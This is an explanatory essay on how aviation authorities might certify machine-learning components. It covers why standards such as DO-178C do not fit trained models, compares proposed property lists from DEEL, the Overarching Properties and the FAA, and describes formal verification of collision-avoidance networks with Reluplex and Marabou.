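# Certifying machine-learning components: the properties they must show, and whether their training must be certified too

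## What is certification, and why does machine learning not fit its rules?

A system is certified when an authority or an independent assessor accepts, on documented evidence, that it meets the safety rules that apply to it. Aircraft need certification before they may carry passengers, and trains, cars and medical devices go through similar approval processes. If a system contains software, part of the evidence concerns the software, and the rules for that part were developed for programs that engineers write line by line from written requirements. In machine learning, engineers instead collect examples of a task, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the numbers inside a mathematical model until its outputs agree with the examples well enough. Manufacturers want such models mainly for tasks that nobody knows how to program by hand, such as recognising objects in camera images.

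Who decides whether a system is acceptable differs by industry. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) oversees the design, production and airworthiness of civil aircraft, and large transport aeroplanes must comply with Part 25 of the federal aviation rules (Sovero, 2026, *Aircraft Certification*). The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has the same role in the EU. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers from Airbus, Renault, the French railways and other firms and laboratories, describes different practices for cars and trains. No authority certifies a car's individual equipment, but the vehicle model as a whole must conform to national and international norms. Manufacturers voluntarily follow ISO 26262, the main standard for safety-related electronics. On European railways, an independent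 assessor examines the system and its safety case (the documented argument that it is safe), and the authority relies on the assessor's opinion.

### From safety rule to evidence

Aviation has the most explicit chain from rule to evidence. The chain starts with a short, very general rule, which for equipment on large aeroplanes in Europe is CS 25.1309. *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) paraphrases this rule and the neighbouring CS 25.1301 as a demand that systems safely perform their intended function under all foreseeable operating and environmental conditions. The rule doesn't tell manufacturers how to prove this, so the authority names means of compliance, which are methods it will accept for showing that a product meets the rule. Most are standards written by industry committees. For software, both EASA and the FAA accept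 DO-178C (ED-12C in Europe). Manufacturers can, in principle, propose other methods. They remained free to do so when the FAA accepted an industry specification in November 2026 as a means of compliance for 65 sections of its rules for smaller aeroplanes, according to AVweb's *FAA Accepts Updated Part 23 Certification Standards*. Finally, the applicant hands over the evidence, which consists of the plans, reviews, test results and records that the standard calls for.

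According to Vidot and colleagues, machine learning does not fit the accepted standards, which sit one level below the top-level rule. They expect the rule itself to stay the same, at least for models that finish their training before installation, because it applies regardless of technology.

The amount of evidence an applicant must provide depends on the harm a failure could do. Early in a design, engineers list the aircraft's functions and work out what would happen if each one failed. The worst credible outcome sets the assurance level, from A (catastrophic) to E (no effect on safety), and the level sets how rigorous development must be. For example, a function that finds the runway in images from a nose camera will have a low level if it only draws a marker on a display and the pilot can see the runway anyway, but a high level if it steers an automatic landing in fog, where a wrong answer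 could destroy the aircraft. Each piece of hardware and software also receives its own level, which takes account of redundancy and other protections in the architecture around it.

Under this scheme, engineers calculate failure rates for hardware but assign no failure probability to software. Redman, Ward and Carrico (2020) point out in *Final Report AFE 87* that this approach assumes development at the assigned level gives enough confidence that no design error in the software will contribute to a hazard. Their report concluded a project of the Aerospace Vehicle Systems Institute (AVSI), a research body at Texas A&M whose project members included Airbus, Boeing, NASA and the FAA. Because the confidence comes from completing a prescribed development process, the approach is usually called process-based certification, and it works only if the process catches design errors.

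### Tracing and coverage in conventional software

DO-178C catches them mainly by tying code to requirements in both directions. Suppose one requirement is to sound a warning when the aircraft is below 500 feet and the landing gear is up. The developer must be able to point to the lines of code that carry it out, and to a requirement that justifies every line of code in the program. A requirement without code means something is missing, while a line without a requirement may do something nobody asked for.

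Engineers then write tests from the requirements, and a tool measures how much of the code the tests exercise, which is called structural coverage. For the most critical software, the criterion is modified condition/decision coverage. Goodloe, in *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, a survey from NASA's Langley Research Center, lists its main parts: the tests must invoke every entry and exit point, and every decision and every condition inside a decision must take each possible outcome. The full criterion also requires tests showing that each condition can change the decision on its own. In the landing-gear example, three tests are enough. The warning should sound when the aircraft is low with the gear up. It should stay silent when the aircraft is low with the gear down, and when it is high with the gear up. Each silent case differs from the first case in only one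 condition, so together the tests show that each condition can change the decision.

If tests based on the requirements leave some code unexecuted, then a test or a requirement is missing, or the code should not be there. According to Redman and colleagues, this combination of requirement-based tests and visible structure supports two claims. The first is that the software does what it should. The second, which is harder to replace, is that it does nothing else.

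All of this depends on having what Goodloe calls an actionable specification, a requirement precise enough to check a program against. In program verification, given a condition ψ on the starting state and a condition φ on the result, a system S is correct if running it from any state where ψ holds ends in a state where φ holds. Anyone who can write down φ, which takes one sentence for the gear warning, can also work out which results would be wrong.

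### How training produces a runway detector

Nobody can write φ for the runway detector, so the developers use supervised learning, which is called supervised because every example comes with the right answer.

They begin with data. They gather images of approaches to many airports, in different weather and light, and people mark the runway in each image; the mark is the label. The developers remove defective images, bring the rest into a common format and split them into three sets. The training set serves to adjust the model, the validation set to choose between variants of it, and the test set, held back until then, to measure the result. (The word "validation" causes some confusion here, since safety engineers already use it for checking that requirements are the right ones.)

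Next comes training. The model is typically a neural network, which consists of layers of small computing units, or nodes. Each node multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function, for instance one that replaces negative values by zero. The first layer takes in the pixels and the last gives the position of the runway. A loss function measures how far the output lies from the label. If the network with weights θ turns image x into output h(x, θ), and image number i has label u(i), then training searches for weights that make the average loss small:

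(1/n) · Σ loss( h(x(i), θ), u(i) ), summed over the n training images.

The search takes many small steps, each shifting the weights in the direction that reduces the loss. When the results satisfy the developers, they freeze the weights. Other engineers then turn the frozen model into code for the aircraft's computer, where it processes images that were not in its training data. Everything up to the freeze is the learning phase. The model with its parameters fixed is the finished model, and together with the processing of its inputs and outputs it forms the learned component that goes into the aircraft.

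Some models keep adjusting their weights in service. The FAA calls these "learning" AI and calls models with frozen weights "learned" AI. Its first approvals will cover only learned AI, as Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer report in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, written from the perspective of the manufacturers Leonardo, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace. Certification evidence applies to a particular version of a product, so it no longer covers a model that changes after approval. Redman and colleagues add that crews train on the assumption that equipment will behave tomorrow as it does today, and that a model could also learn something wrong in service. So that models can still improve from experience, they recommend collecting data in flight, retraining on the ground, then verifying the new frozen model and certifying it again before it replaces the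 old one. The rest of this discussion concerns frozen models unless stated otherwise.

### What breaks

An engineer who tries to apply DO-178C to the finished detector has a problem at the first step, because the standard needs requirements that define the function completely. Vidot and colleagues, who give this example, argue that no text or model can define every way a runway may look under every weather, light and sensor condition. Developers use millions of images instead, hoping that these complete the definition, but it is hard to establish whether they do. Redman and colleagues concluded in 2020 that a training set is not an adequate substitute for a specification, since it may be incomplete and nothing guarantees that it represents the inputs the aircraft will meet. Emergencies are especially difficult because they are the rarest situations in any archive of flights and may be the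 ones in which the function matters most.

Tracing also fails, because the network's behaviour lies in its weights and no single weight corresponds to a requirement. The code that runs the network is short and can be traced well enough, since it multiplies, adds and compares. But an engineer can print out all the detector's weights and connections and find nothing that stands for "ignore taxiways". Without a backward trace from code to the requirement that justifies it, developers lose the usual argument that the software contains no unintended function.

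Coverage is also a poor measure of how well a neural network has been tested, because it is too easy to achieve. In ordinary code, different inputs take different branches, so a test suite needs varied inputs to reach them all. In a network, every image passes through every layer and uses every node. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that a single test case can therefore give 100% coverage. Counting only the nodes that produce a signal above zero would require more images, but Goodloe doubts that this measure means much either. Redman and colleagues remark that developers can often prune more than 90% of a network, removing weights that contribute little, with minimal effect on its performance. Such a network would get full coverage before pruning, even though most of its weights contributed little.

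The remaining problem is that the detector learns its behaviour from data, including any faults in the data. If the people who labelled the images marked a road as a runway a few hundred times, or if almost every image shows dry asphalt at noon, the weights will reflect those faults, and no review of the code will find them. The detector will also make some mistakes even when everyone has worked carefully. A safety assessment that assigns no failure probability to software, as described above, cannot account for a component that is expected to miss, say, one runway in ten thousand.

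A frozen model always gives the same output for the same image on the same computer, so it is misleading to call it non-deterministic. Engineers often use that word to sum up the problems described above, and it also appears in EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the page of a European standards group for aviation. Chance affects earlier steps, such as which images end up in the dataset. Bezzecchi and colleagues are right to insist on this distinction, but they go too far when they add that similar inputs will get consistent responses. Goodloe and the AVSI project both report that a change in an image too small for a person to notice can change the answer, so the detector's output for one image doesn't reliably predict its output for a similar one.

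These problems are more serious for some learned components than for others. Goodloe's example of an easier case is collision avoidance. Engineers know how to build such a system conventionally, so they can write down what a correct output is and check a network against it. They can do the same for a network that only imitates a known calculation to save computing time. Perception is harder because they can't write a complete specification of the correct output.

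### A proof about an image and an approval by an authority

The sensitivity to small changes has given rise to a field of research whose vocabulary collides with that of the regulators. Take a classifier N that looks at an image and answers "runway" or "no runway". For a given image x₀ and a distance δ, researchers try to prove that

for every x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ δ, N(x) = N(x₀).

This means that no image within distance δ of x₀ gets a different answer. Such a proof is called a robustness certificate. It is a mathematical result about one model and the inputs near one input, and no authority is involved. It doesn't show that the answer is correct. If the classifier misses the runway in x₀, the certificate guarantees that it will also miss it in all the neighbouring images. An applicant may well submit robustness certificates as evidence for certification, but they cover a small part of what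 a rule like CS 25.1309 requires. Goodloe suspects that robustness attracts so much research partly because it is one of the few properties that anyone can state exactly.

### The industry's own diagnosis

Two documents formally recorded these difficulties. The AVSI report of 2020 lists eight concerns. Besides those already described, they include simulators, which an applicant would have to qualify before training a model on their output, and sensors that age, ice over or have a scratched lens. The second document, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), came from a joint committee that SAE International and EUROCAE, the American and European standards bodies, set up in 2019. EUROCAE publishes it as ER-022. It reviews the existing standards for software, hardware and whole systems and assesses whether they are compatible with the way developers build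 learned components. Warwick's *Standards Developers Identify Concerns, Next Steps For Certifying AI* reports its conclusion that the existing standards are not adequate and the industry will need new means of compliance. Bezzecchi and colleagues mention a further concern from the same document, which is the difficulty of combining a component whose performance is probabilistic with conventional systems designed for definite answers.

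The diagnosis has some credibility because it comes largely from companies that would like to sell the technology. The committee's remedy, a machine-learning standard called ED-324 (ARP6983 in the United States), has taken longer. SAE International and EUROCAE's slides for the FAA, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave a target date of June 2026, but in late October 2026 EUROCAE still listed the standard as a draft, now due on 31 December. The first edition will cover only levels C and D, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues, and EASA does not intend to accept learned components at levels A or B for the time being.

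Two questions lie behind the delay, and conventional software let certifiers treat them as one. In conventional software, the trace from requirement to code shows both what a program does and how it came to do it. A learned component has no such trace. Its finished model is a file of numbers that anyone can test without knowing where the numbers came from, and the file does not record the choices about images, labels and settings made during training. The first question is which properties the component should show in place of the trace. The second is whether an authority should also require assurance of the data and the training, or may judge the finished model alone.

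## Which properties have been proposed as conditions for certification?

Because a learned component has no trace from requirements to code, several groups have listed properties that it could show instead. Three of these lists come up repeatedly in aviation. In 2019, a working group that the FAA had set up with NASA and industry published three very general properties, meant for any technology. An industrial workgroup based in Toulouse published eight properties in 2021. More recently, the FAA has described six characteristics of a trained model to manufacturers.

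### The eight properties of the DEEL workgroup

The eight properties come from the white paper by Delseny and colleagues, who formed the certification workgroup of DEEL (Dependable and Explainable Learning), a French and Canadian research programme. The programme's mathematicians and data scientists took part in the engineers' meetings. DO-178C and the corresponding standards for cars and railways contain no objectives for collecting data or training a model, so the group asked what properties a system with machine learning should have before anyone certifies it. After discussing the literature and the existing standards, the members settled on these:

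- *Auditability* is the extent to which an independent person can examine how the developers built and verified the system.
- *Data quality* is the extent to which the data are free of defects and have the desired features.
- *Explainability* is the extent to which humans can understand the model's behaviour.
- *Maintainability* is the ability to extend or improve the system while it still meets the requirements that haven't changed.
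- *Resilience* is the system's ability to keep operating after an error or fault.
- *Robustness* has two meanings. Globally, it is the ability to perform the intended function when inputs are abnormal or unknown. Locally, it is the extent to which similar inputs get equivalent responses.
- *Specifiability* is the extent to which a list of requirements can describe the system correctly and completely.
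- *Verifiability* is the ability to determine whether an implementation meets its requirements.

The group considered these properties collectively necessary for machine learning in its industries, but not sufficient.

Delseny and colleagues went through a typical development, from the specification of the function to the initial weights and the optimisation method, looking for places where a designer could introduce a fault. For example, if all the initial weights are set to zero, every node in a layer receives the same corrections, so the nodes never learn to do different things. Ideally, the group would have worked out how such faults affect the safety of the whole system, but training is too opaque and complex for that. It therefore used the eight properties as a substitute for safety and asked how each development choice affects them, for instance whether it makes the model less robust.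 The group doesn't show how the properties, in turn, affect safety.

They also looked for certified systems without machine learning that had raised similar problems. Kalman filters, which estimate an aircraft's position from noisy measurements, depend on empirical data much as a trained model does. Confidence in them comes from a standard for that one function, which recommends in detail the type and number of tests and relies on precise statistics about things such as satellite errors. Copying this solution would require a separate standard for every learned function. The group also tried starting from techniques that already have one of the properties. For example, a decision tree reaches its answer through a series of simple questions, so an engineer can explain the answer by listing those questions. The engineer then has to find out which tasks a decision tree can handle.

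The word "necessary" is hard to take literally, because most of the definitions describe a matter of degree and the white paper sets no minimum. Delseny and colleagues also expect the choice of properties to demonstrate, and the depth of the demonstration, to vary with the system. One of the seven main challenges they identify, reconciling the failure probabilities of safety analysis with the error statistics of machine learning, corresponds to none of the eight properties. They used the list mainly to find out where certification would be difficult, and it is better suited to that than to deciding whether a particular component is acceptable.

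### Intent, correctness and innocuity

The FAA's earlier effort concerned airborne software and electronics in general. According to the NASA report *Understanding the Overarching Properties* (Holloway, 2019), it began in December 2015 with a workshop for invited specialists from industry and government. They wanted to condense the many objectives in existing standards into a few, which they first called "meta-objectives". The FAA presented the resulting three Overarching Properties to the public in Texas in September 2016, and reactions ranged from anger to enthusiasm. The working group then spent most of 2017 and 2018 on criteria for deciding whether a product has the properties. When a European research project found deficiencies in the criteria through case studies, the group published the properties alone.

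The properties are as follows:

- *Intent*: the defined intended behaviour is correct and complete with respect to the desired behaviour.
- *Correctness*: the implementation is correct with respect to the defined intended behaviour, under foreseeable operating conditions.
- *Innocuity*: any part of the implementation that the defined intended behaviour does not require has no unacceptable impact.

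The desired behaviour is everything the stakeholders need the product to do or not to do, including whatever the safety assessment and the regulations require. The defined intended behaviour is the record of this, typically a set of requirements. Foreseeable operating conditions include all known conditions, normal and abnormal. An impact is unacceptable if it compromises the safety assessment. According to Holloway, the group avoided words such as "requirement" and "validation" because people tend to ignore a written definition when they think they already know what a word means.

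For the runway detector, intent means that the developers have recorded completely and correctly what it must do. Correctness means that it does this on a clear day, in glare and with a dirty lens. Innocuity allows a product to contain more than its requirements call for, such as the unused part of a reused component, as long as the surplus does no harm. Tracing can't reveal such a surplus in a neural network, so an applicant would have to argue for innocuity from the network's behaviour and the protections around it.

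Delseny and colleagues considered the three properties too abstract to serve as a means of compliance without refinement, perhaps into a specific set for machine learning. Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021) reviewed 217 papers in *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* They objected that the approach lacks a clear checklist of criteria, which makes it harder to enforce, and noted that it did not seem to have been widely adopted.

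Wasson and Holloway (2022), in *An Introduction to Constructing and Assessing Overarching Properties Related Arguments (OPRAs)*, reply that this is a misunderstanding, because the properties state the goals that any demonstration of safety should reach and do not replace standards such as DO-178C. To show that a product has the properties, the applicant writes a structured argument that sets out the evidence and how it supports the conclusion. The authority then assesses whether the argument holds.

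Daw and Holloway, in *From Skepticism to Understanding*, add that a checklist works only where people already agree on the objectives. With a new technology, the applicant has to propose and justify the objectives, and so negotiates with the authority about what to show as well as how to show it. In response to the criticism that the properties are too abstract, they list fourteen case studies, five of them on systems with learned components, and conclude that real and realistic projects are using the properties successfully. The cases show that engineers can organise an argument around the properties, but none of the fourteen descriptions mentions approval by an authority, which would be the more relevant kind of success.

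### The FAA's six characteristics

The FAA's newer list applies specifically to trained models. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that, in technical meetings with industry, the agency described six characteristics that determine whether a model can reliably meet its operational requirements. Precision is how closely the model's output matches the expected output in the modelling data. Expected error is a statistical measure of the model's prediction error. For the runway detector, precision could be the typical distance between the runway it finds and the one a person marked in the image, and expected error could be an estimate of that distance on future approaches.

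Sensitivity is the change in the output when the input changes, which is close to the DEEL group's local sense of robustness. Level of confidence is a quantitative statistical assessment of how good the model's output is, though it is unclear whether this means one figure for the whole model or one for each output. Data completeness requires the modelling data to cover the domain of valid input values.

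The remaining characteristic, behaviour, is divided into intended and unintended behaviour. Intended behaviour is the output for inputs inside the operational design domain (the stated conditions under which the component is meant to work), and unintended behaviour is the output for inputs outside it. Read literally, this means a detector that misses a runway on a clear day is showing intended behaviour, and only its precision or expected error would reveal the mistake. Engineers who work with DO-178C, by contrast, use "unintended function" for anything a program does that no requirement calls for, whatever the conditions.

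The FAA expects applicants to turn these characteristics into requirements for their own system and provide evidence that the deployed system meets them. This makes its list more practical than the DEEL group's, since an applicant could, for example, commit to a maximum expected error and measure it. But the six characteristics don't cover explainability or what the rest of the aircraft does when the model is wrong.

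### Data, process, model or whole system

The lists have seventeen properties between them. They can be sorted by what an assessor would have to examine:

| List | Property | Belongs to | What an assessor would examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEEL | Auditability | Process | Records of development and verification |
| DEEL | Data quality | Data | The datasets and their labels |
| DEEL | Explainability | Model | Whether people can understand its behaviour |
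| DEEL | Maintainability | Whole system and process | Whether a change, such as retraining, leaves other requirements satisfied |
| DEEL | Resilience | Whole system | Operation after a fault, including monitors and backups |
| DEEL | Robustness | Model (local), whole system (global) | Responses to similar, abnormal and unknown inputs |
| DEEL | Specifiability | Whole system | The written description of the function |
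| DEEL | Verifiability | Model | Whether tests or proofs can settle if it meets its requirements |
| Overarching Properties | Intent | Whole system | The record of what stakeholders need |
| Overarching Properties | Correctness | Model within the system | Its behaviour compared with that record |
| Overarching Properties | Innocuity | Whole system | The effect on safety of anything not required |
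| FAA | Precision | Model | Agreement with the modelling data |
| FAA | Behaviour | Model | Outputs inside and outside the operational design domain |
| FAA | Expected error | Model | Error statistics for predictions |
| FAA | Level of confidence | Model | Statistical quality of the output |
| FAA | Sensitivity | Model | Change in output when the input changes |
| FAA | Data completeness | Data | Coverage of valid input values |

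An authority that makes data quality or auditability a condition for certification brings the learning phase into scope, because an assessor cannot judge the quality of training data from the model's weights alone or audit a development that left no records. This applies to the DEEL list and, to a lesser degree, the FAA's. The FAA has criticised the planned aviation standard for emphasising development processes over the deployed model, yet an assessor still needs the modelling data to check data completeness. The data can be in scope without the training, since the assessor would not need to know how the developers trained the model or which settings they tried.

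Delseny and colleagues suggest that proving properties of a model might sometimes reduce the need for evidence about its learning phase. They refer to a method that has proved certain properties, including robustness, of a small neural network for collision avoidance. The method covers only properties that engineers can express as linear combinations of variables, so it would not help with a requirement such as "find the runway".

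The Overarching Properties mention neither data nor training, but both came up when engineers applied the properties to learned components, because the data define a learned component's task. In one case study that Daw and Holloway list, a neural network monitors the health of a battery in an aircraft's power supply. The engineers established innocuity but could not fully demonstrate intent or correctness, because they could not show that their data were representative enough. In another case, the argument for a vision system that guides aircraft to a runway relied partly on the quality of the training data.

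An assessor can split a property across the data, the training process and the model instead of assigning it to just one of them. Anisetti, Ardagna and colleagues (2023) propose this in *Rethinking Certification for Trustworthy Machine Learning-Based Applications*, which covers software in general rather than aviation in particular. They describe a conventional certification scheme as ⟨p, ToC, E⟩, where p is a property, ToC is the target of certification and E is a procedure for collecting evidence. For machine learning they use three such schemes, one each for the data, the training process and the model, and the overall property is the union of the three parts. For some properties, one of the parts may be irrelevant. They also want the definition of each property to include the method of checking it, since "robust" means little until someone specifies how the attacks on the model are made.

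One example is a program that detects malware from a computer's performance measurements and must be robust against attackers who disturb those measurements. Robustness is assessed separately for the data, the process and the model. The detector passed on data because a check found no misleading samples planted in the training set. It failed on process because its developers had not used the two required hardening techniques, randomised smoothing and adversarial training. It failed on model because it had to catch more than 95% of malware samples that an attacker had modified to escape detection, and it caught none.

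Anisetti and colleagues acknowledge that testing the model might seem to be enough, since a detector that catches nothing is unacceptable however its developers trained it. They answer that the other two parts help users understand the result, because the failure in the process explains the failure of the model. That is plausible, but they don't report retraining the detector with the two techniques to see whether it improves. The example is also weak evidence on whether an authority needs all three parts to make a decision. A model that passes its own test despite faulty data or training would be better evidence.

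### Completing a process or showing properties

Property-based certification, the alternative to DO-178C's process-based approach, bases confidence on showing that the product has a prescribed set of properties. The eight DEEL properties could be used in either approach. Delseny and colleagues explain that in a process-based scheme, an applicant might demonstrate specifiability while specifying the component, robustness and verifiability during verification, and resilience in the safety assessment. In a property-based scheme, some or all of the eight would be the conditions for approval. The two approaches can also be combined.

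The main objection to property-based certification is that nobody has shown a list of properties to be complete. A component may have every listed property and still be dangerous because of something nobody thought to list. For example, a model could do well on all six of the FAA's characteristics and still contribute to an accident because pilots misread its output. Delseny and colleagues name incompleteness as one of the approach's difficulties, and in 2021 they saw no clear consensus on an acceptable set of properties.

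Holloway responds by separating the question of whether a set of properties is sufficient for approval from the question of whether a given product has them. He imagines an infallible oracle that can answer the second question. If the three Overarching Properties are sufficient, an authority with this oracle could approve a product without knowing anything about how it was built. Real authorities have no oracle, so he expects that they will still need insight into the development process, at least until there are substantial breakthroughs.

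On the first question, he concedes that sufficiency is an assumption, but he gives two reasons to accept it for now. Since 2016, supporters have challenged doubters to describe a product that has all three properties but also has a flaw that should prevent its approval, and by 2019 no one had done so. He also points out that nobody ever proved in the abstract that the current methods are sufficient. They have an impressive record in practice, and perhaps such a record would be enough for a property-based approach too.

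The lack of a counterexample is weaker evidence than it seems, because the desired behaviour includes every need that the safety assessment or the regulations identify. Almost any flaw that would justify refusing certification is therefore, by definition, a failure of intent, correctness or innocuity. The set is probably close to complete, but only because it is so general, so most of the difficulty lies in the second question. The appeal to history is also limited, because the record of current methods comes from conventional software, and there is no comparable record for approving learned components by their properties.

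EASA proposed an "abstraction layer" that would extract the properties required for certification from the accepted software and hardware standards and state them independently of any technology. This is a reasonable way to avoid omitting properties that matter in conventional systems. But those standards contain nothing on training data, and Delseny and colleagues doubted that the resulting set of properties would be complete for machine learning.

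The Overarching Properties also assume that the stakeholders know enough to express the desired behaviour, which is doubtful for perception. According to Holloway, applicants need only state this assumption, not justify it. That is harmless for a landing-gear warning, but nobody can completely specify a runway detector, so an applicant who only states the assumption has skipped the hardest part of showing intent.

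Daw and Holloway say it is also a mistake to treat robustness, generalisation (performance on inputs that were not in the training data) or explainability as Overarching Properties themselves. These qualities are relevant but not sufficient, and they fit within the three properties of intent, correctness and innocuity. The required degree of robustness is part of the requirements, so it falls under intent. The tests and analyses that show it fall under correctness, together with an argument for why these methods are enough. Generalisation is treated the same way, except that the applicant must also explain under innocuity why the system stays safe on inputs beyond those tested. On this view, the DEEL and FAA lists complement the Overarching Properties by suggesting what an applicant's requirements should contain. The applicant can then use the three properties to check whether anything is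 missing.

The same paper indicates that a property-based approach can consider the development process as well as the finished model. Daw and Holloway write that an applicant can demonstrate correctness either by showing that the final implementation meets its specification or by following a development process that systematically ensures it does. The conditions attached to the Overarching Properties also include process requirements. Developers must define and follow a process, and they must keep all the evidence under change control. If they work through intermediate steps between the recorded intention and the implementation, they must define a way to show that each step is correct. Holloway's reason for this last condition is that engineers have no trustworthy way to compare the intention with the implementation directly, except in unrealistically simple cases.

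For a learned component, the assessment depends largely on whether the training data count as one of these steps. Delseny and colleagues think an applicant could treat the data as detailed requirements. The applicant would then have to show that the data correctly represent the written requirements and that the model correctly represents the data. This brings the learning phase into the assessment, even though none of the three properties refers to it. If the data don't count, there is no step between a general requirement such as "find the runway" and the trained weights, so the applicant has to compare the two directly, which Holloway considers out of reach for most products.

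## How can a learned component be shown to behave correctly?

A component is correct if it does what someone has specified, so the evidence for correctness depends on how fully the component can be specified. Some learned components only imitate a calculation that engineers already trust, and that calculation serves as a complete reference. For others, engineers can write down a few firm rules, such as "no sharp turn when the other aircraft is far above", but not the whole function. For a runway detector, they have only images and labels.

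### A network in place of a table

ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, has a complete reference. It gives one of five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2019) describes how the designers produce these advisories. They model an encounter as a Markov decision process, in which each manoeuvre leads to various next situations with given probabilities. They then use dynamic programming, working backwards from the possible endings, to compute a large lookup table of the best advisory for every situation.

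*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) reports that the table takes up more than 2 GB, which may be too much for certified avionics hardware. An array of 45 small neural networks can replace it and takes up less than 3 MB.

Engineers can run the networks on every entry in the table and count the disagreements, but this doesn't check the distances, angles and speeds between entries, which the networks also accept. Simulation has the same limit. Developers had previously tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues point out that no number of simulations can show that a continuous function has no faults between the tested points.

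One remedy is to group neighbouring entries with the same advisory into boxes and prove that the network gives that advisory throughout each box. Another is to round every input to the nearest value in the training data before it reaches the network, so the network only processes inputs that engineers have already checked. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023), a presentation from the manufacturer Collins Aerospace, suggests rounding for some low-complexity systems.

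Even a complete reference does not fully settle whether a network is correct. Katz and colleagues report that the networks can sometimes do better than the table, because their output varies continuously while the table's jumps from entry to entry, so a disagreement is not always an error. A network that matched the table perfectly would also reproduce any mistake in the model of encounters on which the table is based.

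### Rules as constraints on inputs and outputs

Engineers can also check a network against individual rules, without using the table. Katz and colleagues did this with ten rules for ACAS Xu. Each of the 45 networks handles one combination of the previous advisory and the time left until the two aircraft lose their vertical separation. Its five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles and two speeds. It has six hidden layers with 300 nodes in total. It gives each of the five advisories a score, and the system selects the one with the lowest score.

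A rule has the form

for every x that satisfies P, the output N(x) satisfies Q,

where P limits the inputs and Q limits the scores. One rule concerns an intruder that is straight ahead and approaching. Its P requires a distance between 1,500 and 1,800 feet, a bearing within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of straight ahead, nearly opposite headings, and speeds of at least 980 feet per second for the aircraft and 960 for the intruder. Its Q says that "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score.

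The solver, called Reluplex, searches for an input that satisfies P and violates Q. Any such input is a counterexample, a specific case in which the network breaks the rule. If the solver proves that no such input exists, the rule holds for all of the infinitely many inputs that P allows. If it runs out of time first, the rule is neither proved nor disproved.

The search is difficult because each node either passes its value on or replaces it with zero. If it were known which each node does, the network would reduce to linear equations and inequalities, which the standard simplex method solves efficiently. But 300 nodes allow 2³⁰⁰ combinations. Reluplex avoids trying them all by letting a node's input and output contradict each other temporarily. It repairs the contradictions one at a time and splits the problem into two cases only when a node has needed repair five times. Splitting on about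 a tenth of the nodes was often enough to settle the rest. But the problem is NP-complete, so some questions are likely to take impractically long with any method.

The results were as follows:

| Situation and rule | Networks tested | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" stays at or below 1,500 | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 |
| Same situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, counterexamples for 35 |
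| Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all |
| Intruder straight ahead, flying away more slowly: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all |
| Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved |
| Intruder far away: "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 1 each | Both proved |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | No answer |
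| Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | Counterexample |
| Intruder nearby after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | Proved |

The proofs took a long time to compute. One of the two rules about a far-away intruder took about 50 hours for a single network. The solver could not finish checking the rule against strong turns at large vertical separation. A pilot would regard that rule as obvious, but it applies to almost any distance, angle and speed.

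The researchers responded differently to the two rules with counterexamples. After "weak left", the network deviated from the table, as simulations had already suggested, and the researchers planned to retrain it. In the 35 other cases they decided that the behaviour was acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, so they may continue a turn even when the intruder is far away. In effect, the rule was too strict. A counterexample shows only that the network violates the rule, and a person has to decide which of them to change. In a certification project, the authority would want to see the reasons for that decision, since dropping every rule that fails would also eliminate the counterexamples.

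The proofs also leave out most possible encounters, which fall under none of the ten rules. At the speeds in the rule about an approaching intruder, two aircraft 1,800 feet apart are less than a second from meeting. A network that broke this rule would be alarming, but following it is little evidence that the network warns early enough.

Each rule also covers only a single advisory, but safety depends on the whole encounter, in which the aircraft turns, the situation changes and the network issues its next advisory. Sheikhi and Bak (2023), in *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification*, note that researchers usually verify these networks without this feedback loop, and they propose a benchmark that includes it. Katz and colleagues left open whether following the advisories prevents collisions.

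They also acknowledge a weakness in the proofs. Reluplex calculates with rounded numbers to save time. It checks the accumulated error at intervals and corrects it, but this doesn't strictly guarantee that a proof is right. An engineer can confirm a counterexample by running the network on it once, but there is no such simple check for a proof, so the authority has to trust the solver.

### A collision-avoidance network without a table

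Cofer's presentation also covers his study with Cong Liu and Denis Osipychev of a collision-avoidance network from Boeing. The network had already flown in a controlled test with two light aircraft. It had learned by reinforcement learning in a simulator, which rewarded it for returning to the planned route and penalised it for coming within 2,000 metres of the intruder aircraft, so there was no table of correct answers. The network had eight inputs, two hidden layers of 64 nodes and one output, the rate of turn.

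The researchers used Marabou, a successor to Reluplex, to find out what the network does when the aircraft are exactly 2,000 metres apart. Marabou accepts only linear constraints, so they had to express "the distance must not shrink" in that form. If both aircraft fly at speed v, the distance d changes at the rate

ḋ = v · [cos(β − ψ) − cos(β − ω)],

where β is the bearing of the intruder, ψ the difference between the two headings and ω the angle through which the aircraft turns in one second. With both angles in brackets between 0 and 180 degrees, the distance shrinks exactly when ω is greater than ψ, which is a linear condition. The aircraft could turn by at most 3 degrees per second, so the researchers considered only heading differences below 3 degrees, where the network's choice decides whether the distance shrinks.

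Marabou found violations for every intruder bearing the researchers sampled. They also described six typical encounters, and in five of them the network could produce a turn they considered wrong. For example, it might fail to turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance. It behaved as expected when the aircraft flew close together in the same direction. The researchers attribute the failures to the training simulations, which rarely reached the critical situations and so gave the network little opportunity to learn what to do in them.

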